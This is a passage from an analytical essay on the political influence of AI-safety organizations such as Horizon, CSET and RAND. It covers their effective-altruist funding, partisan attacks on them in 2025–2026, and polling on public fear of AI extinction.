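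Horizon could still exert influence through selection, because it chooses the fellows before their hosts see them. Horizon says it does not screen for ideology. A critical article in the conservative Washington Examiner, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, partly supports this claim. It reports that some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against burdensome regulation. Its account of the fellows' wider views comes from a source close to Horizon who had socialized with them.

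Horizon's finances look less independent than its rules. Zwetsloot said the plan was for Open Philanthropy to be one of several funders. The Washington Examiner reports that Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit, so the gift could have covered more than four years at that rate. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thinks it is a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies that matter to their funders, an objection that applies even if nobody tells the fellows what to do.

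### Attacks from the right and the left

David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, made a much broader accusation in November 2025. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" financed by effective altruists. He relied on work by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who had mapped hundreds of groups and traced more than $1 billion to a few donors, chiefly Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and benefits.

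Sacks's conclusion about public opinion does not follow from the donations, though the money is real. Weiss-Blatt's total includes money for studying existential risk as well as for reducing it, and few voters read technical papers. Sacks also cited polling in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent of Americans, but the two countries differ in too many ways for that gap to measure the effect of donations. If the donors had taught Americans what to fear, Americans should fear rogue AI most, but participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments worried more about bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

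Sacks was not a neutral judge either. The Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog group hostile to the administration, says his financial disclosure shows that he stood to gain tremendously from deregulation.

The administration returned to the subject in September 2026, after leaders of AI companies called for slower development. In *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, Scribner (2026) reports that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that an under secretary there, Emil Michael, called the ideology "pretty dystopian." Trump called the whole danger a hoax. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) adds that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of trying to "strong arm" the military.

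None of the remarks that Scribner quotes mentions CSET, CHAI or GovAI. Their moderate language may have spared them, or a movement with a strange name may have made a better target. Either way, the Defense Department, one of the main audiences for a security think tank like CSET, was now publicly attacking the philosophy behind much of CSET's funding.

Outside government, partisan writers did name particular organizations. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), from the Foundation for Freedom Online, an advocacy group that campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry, attacks METR, which tests advanced AI models. It objects, among other things, that METR works with RAND, which it says gets more than half its funding from the federal government. If that is right, private donors who fear AI cannot be supplying most of RAND's budget. The complaint also treats closeness to government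 as a reason for suspicion, whereas in the strategic case it is a success.

Crozier (2026) similarly claims in the Washington Examiner that allies of Anthropic back the organizations warning about AI (*Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*). Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn did invest early in Anthropic, and both have funded many such groups. But sharing funders has not led these groups to say the same things, as Transformer showed when it attacked the idea of an AI race with China.

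Writers on the left distrust the centers' world for different reasons. Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) observes that four trustees elect most of Anthropic's board and that one of them runs a leading national security think tank. The socialist magazine objects to the security connection itself. In The New Republic, Gyauch-Lewis's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (2026) ridicules the Trump administration's campaign but also calls the movement a justification for oligarchy. A center that adopts the language of security to reassure conservatives may therefore lose readers who already distrusted the Pentagon.

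### What officials did after the exposure

Officials kept using people from this network after Politico's investigation. Jim Banks, a Republican who entered the Senate in 2025, hosted a Horizon fellow. During the fellowship, Banks's office and that of Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wrote letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority for the best chips. His office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

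The Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Placements are modest evidence of trust, because the offices get technically trained assistants without paying their salaries. Later job offers are better evidence, because the government would have to pay those salaries itself. Two fellows who had worked on export controls, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one at the Commerce Department, received offers to stay in government. The article says many others did too, but gives no number.

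RAND and CSET also kept their access. In October 2023, the same month as Politico's report, RAND president Jason Matheny told colleagues that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and a forthcoming White House action on AI. But he was describing his own organization's success, and the work predated the controversy. The evidence for CSET is stronger, because Helen Toner testified to the Senate in April 2026, after two and a half years of articles like Politico's.

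None of this shows that mild language earned the access. Toner's long experience with Chinese AI and the government's need for people who understand chips may also explain it. Stuart Russell advised the British Foreign Office despite his blunt warnings. A fairer test would be to give officials versions of the same briefing that differ in whether they name the funder and whether they include a frank statement about extinction, then ask whether they would consult the writer again.

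### Whether candor costs less now

Centers that avoided talk of extinction in 2019 could reasonably expect many listeners to find it absurd. By 2026, a large part of the public no longer found it absurd. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the administration began its campaign against effective altruism. The campaign may have publicized the fear it was meant to discredit, though the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were issuing loud warnings at about the same time.

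People elsewhere also seem ready for strict rules. In December 2025, researchers asked people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States to judge hypothetical regulations that varied in their aims and in who would enforce them. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that respondents generally put safety before innovation and preferred international rules to national ones. A center that presents AI policy mainly as a national contest is therefore not following public opinion, although it may be following the views of its readers in government.

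Those readers are the main reason for caution. Officials who have called the danger a hoax are unlikely to welcome a briefing that begins with human extinction, and a center that depends on access to the Pentagon could lose that access. Groups have less to fear if they campaign among voters or advise a government that already discusses loss of control, as Britain's does. The risk of speaking candidly now depends much more on the audience than it did when almost everyone found the subject strange.

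Voters' belief in the danger also gives politicians little reason to act. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction, a quarter of all voters polled, ranked other issues higher.
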